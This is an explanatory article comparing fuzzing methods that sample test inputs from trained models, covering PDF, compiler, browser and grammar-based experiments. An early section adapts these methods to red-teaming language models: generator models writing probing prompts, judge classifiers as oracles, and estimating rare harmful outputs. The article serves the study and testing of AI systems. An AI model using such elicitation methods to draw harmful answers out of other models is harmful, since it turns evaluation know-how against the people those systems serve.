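# What fuzzing with learned input models suggests for stress-testing language models

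## What does it mean to sample test inputs from a trained language model?

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically generated inputs and watching for faults. Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, trace the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used it for a tool that sent streams of random characters to other software. By the time of their survey, Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft all used fuzzing in their secure development. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service for open-source projects, has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, with a false positive rate that Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, describe as near zero.

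Most fuzzers generate inputs using rules that people set. Some instead sample inputs from a sequence model, which is a statistical model, usually a neural network, trained on sample files or programs to estimate which character is likely to come next. The model can then generate new ones one character at a time. These inputs might reach code that random changes miss, and nobody has to write down the rules of the file format first.

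Large language models are also sequence models, trained on far more text, and they are now tested themselves. An evaluator who wants to know whether a language model will ever help with a crime or deceive its user has to search an enormous space of inputs for failures that may be rare, much as a fuzzer does. But a language model does not crash when it gives a bad answer, and the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next, so it is unclear how much of the fuzzer's method applies to language models.

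### The fuzzing loop

A fuzzer repeatedly makes an input, runs the program on it, records what happened during the run, and decides whether the program failed. Many fuzzers also use the record of past runs to help choose the next input.

*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) defines failure formally. A program *f* turns an input *x* into a behaviour *g*(*x*), and *x* has exposed a bug if *g*(*x*) belongs to the set *B* of abnormal behaviours. In practice nobody has a complete list of *B*, so the tester needs an *oracle*, which decides whether a test has revealed a failure. The usual oracle in fuzzing is the crash. The operating system stops the program with a fatal signal, and the fuzzer saves the input that caused it. This takes almost no effort and requires no knowledge of the correct output.

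Not every bug causes a crash. Manès and colleagues point out that a faulty memory write may replace one valid address with another, so that the program finishes with a wrong result. Developers therefore compile extra checks, known as sanitizers, into the program under test. AddressSanitizer, a common one, aborts the run on many memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, but slows the program by 73% on average. A tester can also run two implementations of the same standard and treat any disagreement as a failure. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) lists this option alongside crashes and sanitizer reports.

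Fuzzers most often record *code coverage*, the set of instructions or branches of a program that a group of tests has executed. The Fuzzing Book's *Code Coverage* explains that when bugs are too scarce to judge tests by the number they find, testers need a proxy for the likelihood of finding one. Coverage can also guide the search. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (Vikram, 2026) describes a method that the fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop made popular after 2013. The fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, alters one of them, and adds the altered version to the pool only if it executes a branch that no earlier input had reached.

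Code coverage is still a proxy, though. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that should return a sorted list without changing the original. A test that checks only the returned list can execute every line of the function and still miss a bug that scrambles the original. A fuzzer depends on its oracle to check whether the code it executes behaves correctly.

### Where the inputs come from

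Random characters make poor tests for any program that expects structured input. The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation-Based Fuzzing* gives the example of a program that accepts web addresses. With 96 printable characters, the chance that a random string begins with "http://" is 1 in 96⁷, or about 1 in 75 trillion. The program rejects almost every test at the first check, so the code after that check almost never runs.

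*Mutation* avoids the problem by starting from an input that already works, called a seed, and changing it slightly. The fuzzer may flip a bit, delete or insert a character, add a small number to a value, or splice in a piece of another file. Suppose the seed is a valid 38-character address starting with "http://" and the tester wants one starting with "https://". A fuzzer that picks at random among three kinds of change has to choose insertion, the letter "s" and the right position, which takes about 3 × 96 × 38, or roughly 11,000, attempts on average. A computer can make that many quickly. For compilers and other programs with strict input languages, however, most random byte changes break the syntax, so the program again rejects the input early.

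*Generation from a grammar* builds inputs from scratch according to a written specification of what is legal. A grammar for arithmetic might allow an expression to be a number, an expression in brackets, or two expressions with an operator between them. Expanding those rules at random yields long, deeply nested formulas like those shown in *Language Based Fuzzing* (Zeller, 2021). No person would type them, but an interpreter still has to handle them. The drawback is that someone must write the grammar. Legal syntax also doesn't guarantee an interesting test. Vikram gives the example of a compiler for a small typed version of Python, in which one check runs only if the program being compiled contains a class that inherits from another class and redefines one of its methods. A random grammatical program will rarely contain such a pair of classes.

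*Generation from a trained model* replaces the written rules with probabilities estimated from examples. *Learn&Fuzz* (Godefroid, Peleg and Singh, 2017) did this for the text objects inside PDF files, a format whose specification runs to more than 1,300 pages. A grammar classifies each string as legal or illegal, whereas a trained model of this kind gives every string some probability, small for malformed ones but above zero. Its samples therefore include inputs that are almost right. The share of samples that the program accepts as well formed, called the *pass rate*, depends on how well the model has learned the format and how the fuzzer draws from it.

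*Heuristic sampling* means making or altering inputs by hand-set rules. Random byte changes and written grammars are both examples, and so is any hand-set departure from a trained model's probabilities. Fuzzers that use a trained model usually make some departure of this kind, so heuristic sampling and sampling from a trained model often overlap.

### From next-character probabilities to a whole input

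A sequence model works on characters or on *tokens*, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Given the text so far, it produces a *predictive distribution*, which assigns a probability to each possible next character or token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) describes the mechanics. The network computes one score per token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that they are all positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the network to make the sequences in the training data more probable.

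The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Suppose that at some point in a file a model gives "t" a probability of 0.2, "r" after "t" 0.3, "u" after "tr" 0.9 and "e" after "tru" 0.95. The probability that the word "true" comes next is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.05. If a program draws each character from the predictive distribution and appends it before drawing the next, it generates each complete input with exactly the probability that the product gives, without having to calculate probabilities for whole files.

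These probabilities measure how typical a string is of the training data. Aboulalaâ distinguishes typicality from correctness, which matters because a tester may care most about inputs that are legal but very untypical.

### Decoding rules

The model supplies a distribution, and something else has to choose. A *decoding rule* turns a predictive distribution into text.

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely token, so the same opening always leads to the same continuation. That is of little use for generating a million different test files. In prose, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that rules that maximise probability also give bland text that often falls into loops. *Sampling* draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so even a model that strongly favours one token at each step produces variety. If the most likely character had a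 probability of 0.90 at each of 100 steps, a sequence containing only the most likely characters would turn up about once in 38,000 draws.

*Temperature* is a number T that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. The rule raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total so that the results again sum to one:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

Suppose three possible next characters have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. At T = 2 the power is one half, so the rule takes their square roots, 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, and divides each by the sum, 1.349, to get about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. At T = 0.5 the rule squares the probabilities to get 0.81, 0.0081 and 0.0001, which become about 0.99, 0.01 and 0.0001 after division. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches zero the rule approaches greedy decoding.

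These shifts add up over a whole input. If the same three probabilities applied at each of 50 positions, which is unrealistic, the chance that the rarest character appears at least once would be about 39% at temperature 1, 98% at temperature 2 and 0.6% at temperature 0.5. Raising the temperature thus moves a fuzzer from files that nearly always follow the most common pattern to files that nearly always break it somewhere.

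*Truncation* removes unlikely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, where k is fixed. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example above, p = 0.95 keeps the first two characters, with probabilities of about 0.91 and 0.09, while p = 0.8 keeps only the first. Truncation matters more for long outputs. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, sampling is then almost certain to pick at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake. Truncation helps a writer avoid such mistakes, but for a tester it removes both useless noise and odd inputs that might expose a fault.

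*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) shows that greedy decoding and temperature sampling both follow from one objective, which trades the model's scores against a penalty term. This result doesn't determine which decoding rule a tester should choose.

### Sampling prompts and sampling answers

A language model can generate test inputs as well as be tested on them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a *generator model* wrote questions, the *target model* under test answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive replies. A model or classifier that evaluates replies in this way is a *judge*, and it replaces the crash as the oracle.

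| | Fuzzing a program | Evaluating a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A file, a piece of code or a network message | A prompt, with one or many sampled answers |
| Feedback | Code coverage, in many fuzzers | Verdicts on earlier answers, where the method uses feedback |
| Oracle | A crash, a sanitizer report or a disagreement between implementations | A judge applied to the answer |
| Goal | Execute new code and expose bugs | Find a behaviour, or learn how often it occurs |

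The first row does not show the largest difference. A conventional program usually behaves the same way each time a fuzzer gives it the same input, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. An evaluator can therefore sample prompts, the target model's answers, or both. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls these the two axes of safety evaluation and notes that existing work has mostly explored the prompts, taking one or a few answers for each. The basic quantity for answers is the *elicitation probability*, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt shows the behaviour in question.

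Two imaginary target models show why sampling prompts and sampling answers need separate treatment. The first gives a harmful answer every time to one prompt in 10,000. The second gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, whatever the prompt. An evaluator who draws 10,000 prompts at random and takes one answer to each has about a 63% chance of seeing a failure with each model. If the evaluator instead takes 10,000 answers to one randomly chosen prompt, the chance is still about 63% for the second model, but the first will almost certainly show no failures. Repeating a prompt that has already failed tells the models apart, because only the first is likely to fail again.

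The target model's decoding rule is part of what the evaluator tests. Perez and colleagues ran their target chatbot with top-p sampling at 0.8, which made many unlikely continuations impossible. Results at that setting do not carry over to the same network sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, which draws from the model's own distribution.

An evaluator who only wants to find a behaviour needs just one clear instance and can choose prompts as freely as a fuzzer chooses files. Estimating how often the behaviour occurs is harder, because a frequency is meaningful only for a particular population of prompts. A generator model that is biased towards provocative questions will find failures sooner, but the failure rate on those questions is not the rate that ordinary users would encounter. When Jones and colleagues forecast deployment failures from a small evaluation, they therefore assume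 that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

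## Does sampling from a learned distribution reach more code than random changes?

Sampling from a trained model reached slightly more code than random changes did in the first experiment to compare the two. Godefroid and colleagues trained a neural network on objects from PDF files and ran its output through the PDF parser of Microsoft's Edge browser. Their best method executed 567,634 distinct instructions. Random changes to real PDF objects executed 564,195, or 0.6% fewer. Some later studies found much larger gaps, but these depend heavily on which random changes each study used for comparison.

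### Training a network on PDF objects

A PDF file stores its content in objects, which are blocks of text that start with an identifying number and the word "obj" and end with "endobj". An object may hold a line of text, a list of coordinates or a dictionary of named properties. The file also contains a table with the address of every object, and a trailer that gives the table's location. Godefroid and colleagues trained their network only on the objects, whose rules take up about 70% of the PDF specification. They judged the addresses and counters in the table too hard for a neural network to learn. They also left out images and other binary data because existing fuzzers handled those well.

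The training set held about 63,000 objects from 534 PDF files. Microsoft's Windows fuzzing team had chosen these files from a larger collection as a subset that executed the same instructions as the whole collection. The real objects were therefore already a strong set of tests for any generator trained on them to beat.

The network was an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one character at a time and keeps a memory of earlier characters. It had two layers of 128 units each. The team joined all the objects into one long text, cut it into pieces of equal length, and trained the network to predict the next character at every position. They saved copies of the network after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs (passes through the data). Training for all 50 epochs took about ten hours.

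A PDF parser needs a whole file, so the team had to put each generated object inside one. The PDF format lets an editor update a document by appending a new version of an object, with a new table and trailer. The team used this feature to overwrite the last object in a valid PDF file, called the host. They used the three smallest files in their collection as hosts and combined every generated object with all three.

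They measured coverage as the number of distinct machine instructions the parser executed, and counted a file as passing if the parser logged no error message. To detect bugs, they ran the parser under AppVerifier, a Microsoft tool that catches memory corruption.

### Four ways to choose the next character

Every generated object starts with "obj" and continues until the network produces "endobj". Godefroid and colleagues compared four rules for choosing the characters in between.

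*NoSample* is greedy decoding. The team ruled it out for fuzzing because it starts every object from the same three letters and so produces the same object every time.

*Sample* draws every character from the predictive distribution and changes nothing. It combines patterns from different training objects and sometimes makes mistakes.

*SampleSpace* draws at random only after a space or line break, and takes the most likely character everywhere else. Because only the first character of each word is random, fewer keywords are misspelt, but the output is also less varied. Names in PDF begin with a slash, so if the random draw picks a slash, greedy decoding chooses the rest of the name.

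*SampleFuzz* adds deliberate errors to Sample, which makes it a form of heuristic sampling. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw a character from the predictive distribution and note its probability.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the character's probability and the random number both exceed their thresholds, replace the character with the least likely one in the distribution.
4. Append the result to the object. If the object has passed a maximum length, throw it away and start again.

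The team set both thresholds to 0.9. Suppose the network has written "/Typ" and gives "e" a probability of 0.98. Sample would almost always write "e". SampleFuzz usually does too, but one time in ten it writes the character with the lowest probability. If the network is partway through a page coordinate and gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, no digit passes the first threshold, so SampleFuzz keeps the character it sampled.

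The paper's text and its printed algorithm differ on how often a character is altered. The text describes the second threshold, 0.9, as the probability of altering a character, which would mean altering nine in ten of the positions where the model is confident. The algorithm substitutes a character only when the random number is above 0.9, so it alters about one in ten of those positions.

SampleFuzz assumes that where the model predicts a character confidently, the format allows few alternatives. A wrong character there contradicts something the parser probably relies on. A random byte change may land in the text of a bookmark, where almost any character is legal.

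### Pass rate and coverage

The network learned the format well. More than 70% of the files made with Sample passed after only 10 epochs, and 97% of those made with SampleSpace passed after 50 epochs. None of the generated objects exactly matched a training object, so the network was not just copying whole examples.

Coverage was harder to improve. As a baseline, Godefroid and colleagues combined 1,000 random real objects from the training set with the three hosts, which covered 553,873 instructions. They then tested 1,000 generated objects from each of ten combinations, pairing Sample or SampleSpace with each of the five saved networks. Only Sample after 40 epochs covered more instructions than the real objects. It added 6,658 instructions and lost 660, for a net gain of about 1%.

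The team used the 40-epoch network in a larger comparison, with 30,000 files per method. Some methods used a simple mutation fuzzer, Random, which replaces about one byte in a hundred with a random value.

| Method | Objects used | Instructions executed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SampleFuzz | Sampled, with some confident characters replaced | 567,634 | 68.24% |
| Sample+Random | 1,000 from Sample, with ten altered copies of each | 566,964 | 41.81% |
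| Sample-10K | 10,000 from Sample, unaltered | 565,590 | 78.92% |
| baseline+Random | 1,000 real objects, with ten altered copies of each | 564,195 | 44.05% |
| SampleSpace+Random | 1,000 from SampleSpace, with ten altered copies of each | 563,930 | 36.97% |

Godefroid and colleagues concluded that the goals of learning and fuzzing conflict. A perfectly trained model would generate only well-formed objects, so the parser would never run its error-handling code, while a badly trained model would generate objects that the parser rejects at once. The most useful inputs are mostly correct and wrong in a few places. In their experiments, the best pass rate seemed to be around 65% to 70%.

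The comparison between Sample and SampleSpace supports this. SampleSpace had the higher pass rate throughout, but at 40 epochs Sample executed 10,799 instructions that SampleSpace missed, and missed only 1,680 that SampleSpace executed. Paduraru and Melemciuc (2018), in *An Automatic Test Data Generation Tool using Machine Learning*, also found that the method with the higher pass rate reached less code when they used their own tool. They suggest that the program under test runs some of its more detailed checks only when an input mixes correct and slightly invalid parts.

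The larger comparison gives less support to the idea that a lower pass rate generally leads to more coverage. SampleSpace+Random had the lowest pass rate and also the lowest coverage, while Sample-10K had the highest pass rate and still covered more code than two of the three methods that added random changes. The pass rate may be too crude a measure to predict coverage. A file that fails at its first character and a file that fails deep inside a nested dictionary both count as one failure, although the second has tested far more of the parser.

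It is also unclear how badly SampleFuzz damaged its objects. An object with 20 confident positions has an 88% chance of at least one substitution, yet more than two-thirds of the files passed. The parser evidently accepts many misplaced characters, or at least does not log an error for them. The length limit may also have raised the pass rate, since SampleFuzz discards any object in which the errors stop the network from producing "endobj" within that limit.

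### How much the result shows

The differences in the table are small. SampleFuzz led Sample+Random by 670 instructions, or 0.1%, and the best and worst methods differed by only 0.7%. This is partly because the three host files alone accounted for 494,652 instructions, about 90% of what the baseline of real objects reached, so every method started with most of its final score. Subtracting the hosts' share leaves roughly 73,000 instructions for SampleFuzz and 69,500 for baseline+Random. That lead of about 5% is still modest, but it is a fairer estimate of what the generated objects contributed.

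The methods also used different numbers of distinct objects. Sample-10K had 10,000, while baseline+Random had ten altered copies of each of 1,000 real objects. This matters because going from 1,000 sampled objects to 10,000, without any random changes, raised coverage by 6,173 instructions, nearly twice SampleFuzz's lead over baseline+Random. Altering 10,000 of the 63,000 available real objects once each would have been a stronger comparison and might have closed the gap.

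The same problem affects the evidence for adding errors. The Sample+Random set covered about 7,500 more instructions than the 1,000 objects from Sample, and Godefroid and colleagues attribute the increase to error-handling code. But Sample-10K achieved about four-fifths of that increase with more objects and no random changes.

The team also reported no repeated trials. Every method in the table involves chance, and all the generated objects came from one trained network, so a second run could easily have given a different order, at least for methods 670 instructions apart. Repetition has since become common in this field. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025), which uses large language models to alter a fuzzer's inputs, ran each pairing of a fuzzer and a program three times to reduce the effect of chance. Errors in the set-up can matter even more than chance. A 2023 study found that the neural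 fuzzer NEUZZ performed poorly, but *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) attributed that result to bugs in the study's code and mistakes in how it collected its data.

The evidence that the methods reached different code is stronger. SampleFuzz executed 2,622 instructions that Sample+Random missed, and Sample+Random executed 1,952 that SampleFuzz missed. A tester with time for both would gain more from running both than from running only the one that reached more code.

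None of the runs in the table found a bug, which is unsurprising because Microsoft had already fuzzed this parser for months and fixed every bug it found. The only bug came from a longer run, in which Sample+Random, the method that placed second on coverage, tested 300,000 files over nearly five days. One file of ordinary size sent the parser into an unexpected recursion until it ran out of stack memory, and the Edge team confirmed and fixed the bug. No other method had a run of that length, so this result does not show that sampled objects find bugs that altered real objects would miss.

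### A second test on PDF files

Zakeri Nasrabadi, Parsa and Kalaee (2018), in *Format-aware Learn&Fuzz*, rebuilt the method for MuPDF, an open-source PDF viewer, because Microsoft had not released the data or the Edge parser. They trained on 500,000 objects from more than 6,000 PDF files and picked hosts with high, low and average coverage. Their fuzzer, IUST-DeepFuzz, also handles binary data. The network learns to write a placeholder where an image or other binary stream belongs, and the fuzzer replaces it with a randomly altered stream from a real file.

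They first tested plain sampling from four networks at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. In most cases the generated objects covered less code than the same number of real ones, as in nine of the ten combinations in the Edge experiment. Raising the temperature increased coverage for only one network, and a temperature of 1 generally worked best. The network with the best coverage was fairly small, with two layers of 128 units, even though two of the others predicted the next character more accurately.

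Zakeri Nasrabadi and colleagues then compared two places to put an error. Their MetadataNeuralFuzz follows the logic of SampleFuzz and replaces characters the network predicted with a probability above 0.9, on the theory that these belong to the file's format. Their DataNeuralFuzz replaces characters with a probability below 0.5, which are more likely to belong to the file's content. Both substitute the least likely character at about one in ten eligible positions.

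Each method produced 10,000 files from the host with the highest coverage. DataNeuralFuzz's files made MuPDF execute 19.36% of its basic blocks, which are runs of instructions with no branch in the middle. The figure was 18.43% for MetadataNeuralFuzz, 17.10% for the paper's version of SampleFuzz, and 6.17% for FileFuzz, a simple mutation fuzzer.

In these results, errors placed where the model was uncertain reached more code than errors placed where it was confident, contrary to the idea behind SampleFuzz. Zakeri Nasrabadi and colleagues suggest that a broken format character often gets the file rejected during parsing, whereas odd content survives to the rendering stage, where there is more code to reach. But DataNeuralFuzz also feeds the altered character back to the network, so one error can lead to others, while MetadataNeuralFuzz does not. Either difference could account for the gap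 of about 5% in the number of blocks reached.

SampleFuzz's lower score is harder to interpret because that method ran with a different type of network, which had predicted PDF text less accurately. The final comparison also has no row for plain sampling, so it cannot show whether adding errors helped.

The threefold lead over FileFuzz is probably due more to how FileFuzz was used than to random changes themselves, which do far better when they leave the surrounding structure intact. The test files in the earlier experiments covered on the order of 20,000 basic blocks, but FileFuzz reached only 7,563 when it altered copies of the host with the highest coverage. Its changes must have broken many files so badly that MuPDF stopped processing them early. In the Edge experiment, Random altered only the object added to the host, and it trailed by 0.6%.

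IUST-DeepFuzz found no faults in MuPDF, though DataNeuralFuzz produced several warnings about unsafe functions. A set of 10,000 files took about 28 hours to run, which is short for fuzzing.

### Compilers

A C compiler is a stricter test of a generator than a PDF parser, because one unmatched bracket can make an entire program invalid. In *DeepFuzz*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a network with two layers of 512 units on 10,000 short programs from the test suite of GCC, a widely used C compiler. DeepFuzz modifies existing test programs rather than writing whole new ones. It gives the network part of a program as opening text and adds the network's continuation to that program.

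This change makes greedy decoding usable because different openings lead to different continuations. NoSample had a higher pass rate than Sample or SampleSpace at every stage of training, peaking at 82.63% after 30 epochs. Pass rates then fell slightly. Liu and colleagues think this may be due to overfitting, where a network learns its training examples too closely and handles new text less well.

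They measured how much coverage of GCC increased when they added 10,000 generated programs to the 10,000 originals. With new lines inserted at several different places in each program, the gains in percentage points were:

| Coverage measure | NoSample | Sample | SampleSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 5.41 | 7.76 | 7.14 |
| Functions | 1.22 | 2.13 | 2.44 |
| Branches | 3.12 | 3.11 | 3.21 |

The method with the highest pass rate had the smallest gain in lines and functions, as one would expect from the Edge experiment. The order of the other two is less clear. In Liu and colleagues' figures, SampleSpace did better than Sample on functions and branches, although they describe Sample as the best on all three measures. SampleSpace also led on functions and branches when they replaced existing lines with generated ones. Sample beat SampleSpace on every measure only when they inserted all the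 new lines at a single place, and the gains there were below one percentage point.

Where the new code was inserted affected coverage much more than how the network chose its characters, so a tester who compared only decoding rules would have missed the largest effect. With Sample, inserting lines at one place raised line coverage by 0.38 points, while spreading them over several places raised it by 7.76.

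Liu and colleagues also compared DeepFuzz with Csmith, an established tool that generates random C programs. Adding 10,000 programs from Csmith raised GCC's line coverage by 0.45 points, compared with 7.14 for DeepFuzz. On Clang, another C compiler, the gains were 0.15 for Csmith and 5.35 for DeepFuzz. But DeepFuzz modified human-written tests, while Csmith generated complete programs. Liu and colleagues did not test random edits to the same human-written tests, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the trained network rather than from editing good tests in many places.

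DeepFuzz did find bugs, with eight newly confirmed in GCC. In one case it inserted a call that passed a built-in function a pointer to a type that the program never fully defined. The line followed C's syntax but made no sense, and the compiler failed with an internal error instead of reporting the mistake. A model can learn the syntax well and still generate useful errors in meaning, so the conflict between learning a format and breaking it need not be as sharp as the PDF results suggest.

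### A browser experiment with a mutation baseline

The most direct comparison with random changes comes from Sablotny, Jensen and Johnson (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Fuzz Testing Web Browsers*. They trained networks to write HTML tags, sampled from the networks without adding errors, and tested the output on Firefox. They generated the 409,000 training tags with an existing hand-written fuzzer, which let them control how complicated the tags were.

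They also dealt with several weaknesses of the Edge experiment. They trained networks with one to six layers and two kinds of memory unit, and repeated each design 15 times with different data splits and starting values, for a total of 180 networks. They compared the networks' output with new tags from the hand-written fuzzer, and with copies of such tags in which they replaced between 0.1% and 51.2% of the characters at random. Firefox runs some background code unrelated to the page, so they loaded a blank page 1,024 times and excluded any code that ran during those loads.

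The better networks matched and sometimes exceeded the hand-written fuzzer's coverage, and they reached code that the random changes did not. The code reached by the best design overlapped by 78% with the code reached by all the mutated sets combined. Networks that made fewer HTML errors generally reached more code, and some of the weaker networks' output was barely recognisable as HTML.

Sablotny and colleagues therefore saw no conflict between learning the format and covering the program, and no need for SampleFuzz. They suggest that their larger training set may explain the difference, or that the networks in the Edge experiment had overfitted and needed extra randomness to produce anything new. Their training data contained no nested tags, but even the best networks sometimes followed a valid opening tag with the wrong closing tag, which left the first tag open and nested later tags inside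 it. They think these mistakes let the networks reach code that the original fuzzer had not. SampleFuzz was designed to introduce a few errors into otherwise correct input, but here plain sampling produced them without a special rule.

The experiment is limited because its training data came from a fuzzer rather than real web pages, and the tags were deliberately simple. A network that has learned to imitate a good fuzzer also benefits from some of the work people put into writing that fuzzer.

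### PDF fuzzing since then

More recent work on PDF readers uses language models differently. *From Documentation to Zero-day Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) tests the part of a PDF reader that runs JavaScript embedded in a document. Its fuzzer, PDFuzzer, has a large language model read the documentation, write a grammar for each available function and work out which functions depend on one another. A constraint solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, then helps build the test files.

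On Adobe Acrobat Reader, Foxit PDF Reader and PDF-XChange Editor, PDFuzzer achieved up to 48% higher coverage over 24 hours than five other tools, including one that gets test inputs more directly from a language model. In two weeks, PDFuzzer found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities, while no other tool found more than six.

These results are not comparable with those for the Edge parser because the code under test is different, but they do point to a weakness of sampling inputs one character at a time. Many of the faults Guo and colleagues sought appear only after a sequence of related calls. For instance, a script has to create a form field before removing it, and both calls have to use the same name. A sampled script may get this right if the model has learned the pattern well enough, whereas PDFuzzer encodes the requirement explicitly and its solver enforces it.

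## How do fuzzers get inputs that the model thinks unlikely?

A generator that has learned its training data well mostly recombines what those data contain. Developers and users have usually run inputs of that kind already, so the bugs that remain often lie in inputs nobody has thought to write. For example, this line crashed Rhino, a JavaScript engine written in Java:

`var { a: {} = 'b' } = {};`

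The line is legal but uses a destructuring assignment, which few real programs contain. This kind of assignment takes an object apart and assigns the pieces to variables. Soremekun, Pavese and colleagues generated the line in *Inputs from Hell* by measuring which features are common in real files and then favouring the less common ones. A fuzzer can also raise the model's sampling temperature, or show a pretrained model inputs that exposed bugs in the past.

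### Learning probabilities for a grammar

Soremekun and colleagues start with a written grammar for the input format and a few sample files. They parse each file to find which grammar rules produce it, and count how often each alternative within a rule occurs. Dividing each count by the total for its rule gives the alternative's probability, and a grammar with these probabilities is called a *probabilistic grammar*.

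They illustrate this with a program that evaluates arithmetic. Its grammar has five rules:

- An expression is a term, or an expression plus or minus a term.
- A term is a factor, or a term multiplied or divided by a factor.
- A factor is an integer, a factor with a sign in front, or an expression in brackets.
- An integer is one digit, or a digit followed by another integer.
- A digit is any of the characters 0 to 9.

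Suppose the only sample is `1*(2+3)`. Parsing it uses the expression rule three times: for the whole input, for `2+3`, and for the `2` to the left of the plus sign. The first and last are single terms and the second is an addition, so a single term gets a probability of two-thirds and an addition one-third. Counting the other rules' uses the same way gives the "common" column below.

| Rule | Alternative | Count | Common | Inverted |
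|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Single term | 2 | 66.7% | 0% |
| | Addition | 1 | 33.3% | 0% |
| | Subtraction | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Term | Single factor | 3 | 75% | 0% |
| | Multiplication | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| | Division | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Factor | Integer | 3 | 75% | 0% |
| | Expression in brackets | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| | Plus sign in front | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| | Minus sign in front | 0 | 0% | 50% |
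| Integer | One digit | 3 | 100% | 0% |
| | Digit and another integer | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Digit | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 each | 33.3% each | 0% |
| | Any other digit | 0 | 0% | 14.3% each |

With the common probabilities, the fuzzer produces inputs such as `3*1*3` and `((2))+3`, which only rearrange the sample's digits and operators.

### Inverting the probabilities

For uncommon inputs, the fuzzer replaces each count w with its reciprocal and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

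new pᵢ = (1/wᵢ) ÷ (1/w₁ + 1/w₂ + …)

If three alternatives occurred 90, 9 and 1 times in the samples, their probabilities change from 90%, 9% and 1% to about 1%, 10% and 89%. An alternative with a count of zero would get infinite weight, so the unseen alternatives share all the probability equally and the others get none. In the example, each of the seven unseen digits gets one-seventh.

Inversion is the temperature formula with T set to −1, and it reverses the order of the options, so the least likely becomes the most likely. At any positive temperature, the most likely option stays the most likely, and even a very high temperature only brings the options close to equal.

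In the table's inverted grammar, an expression always becomes another expression minus a term, so generation would never end by itself. The fuzzer counts the expansions and, after a set limit, chooses the alternatives that finish soonest. This produces long chains of divisions and subtractions, such as one that begins `+5 / -5 / 7 - +0`. Every integer in the printed examples has a single digit, although the inverted grammar gives single-digit integers a probability of zero. The limit evidently shapes these inputs too, and Soremekun and colleagues acknowledge that its effects are hard to determine.

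### What common and inverted inputs reached

The team tested 20 open-source Java programs: 13 that read JSON data, five that read CSS style sheets and two that run JavaScript. For each format, they learned probabilities from five random GitHub files, then generated 100,000 files with each approach. They measured code coverage by the number of methods (named blocks of Java code) that each program called.

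Common sampling reached 3,497 methods across the 20 programs, and inverted sampling reached 3,022. Common sampling led on 15 programs and tied with inverted sampling on two. Inverted sampling led on Rhino, where it reached 201 methods to common sampling's 107, and by smaller margins on the CSS programs CSSValidator and closure-style.

Neither inverted nor common sampling reliably covers more code, and the overall gap between them depends heavily on the sample files. In the main experiment, inverted sampling reached 14% fewer methods than common sampling, but with two other random sets of five files it reached only 4% and 6% fewer. With ten sample files, it reached 22% more.

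Common and inverted inputs use the code differently. The sample files produced 849 distinct sequences of four consecutive method calls. Common sampling reproduced 803 of these, and inverted sampling reproduced 479. *Inputs from Hell Generating Uncommon Inputs from Common Samples* (Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, found that inverted inputs made each program call between 6 and 25 methods that the samples never triggered. It also found that inversion changed almost nothing for CSS, because the samples used the grammar's alternatives about equally often, and inverting nearly equal probabilities leaves them nearly equal.

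Inversion looks more useful when one counts failures. Each method triggered nine distinct exceptions, which are errors that Java raises. Common sampling found its nine in four programs, and inverted sampling found its nine in seven. The methods had four exceptions in common, so each found five that the other missed. Some of the exceptions are a parser's syntax errors, which may mean only that the parser rejects input that the grammar allows. But six of the 14 match severe bugs in the programs' bug records.

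Of the five exceptions that only inverted sampling found, the most frequent occurred in 0.23% of inverted files, so a much shorter run could easily have missed all five. Kirschner and Soremekun (2025), in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation*, later used both methods as baselines on ten of the same programs, with only about 240 inputs per program.

| Choice of alternatives | Code coverage | Exceptions, total | Exceptions, distinct | Size of all inputs |
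|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 21.73% | 328 | 3 | 4 kB |
| Common | 32.30% | 449 | 9 | 1,203 kB |
| Inverted | 14.56% | 480 | 2 | 187 kB |

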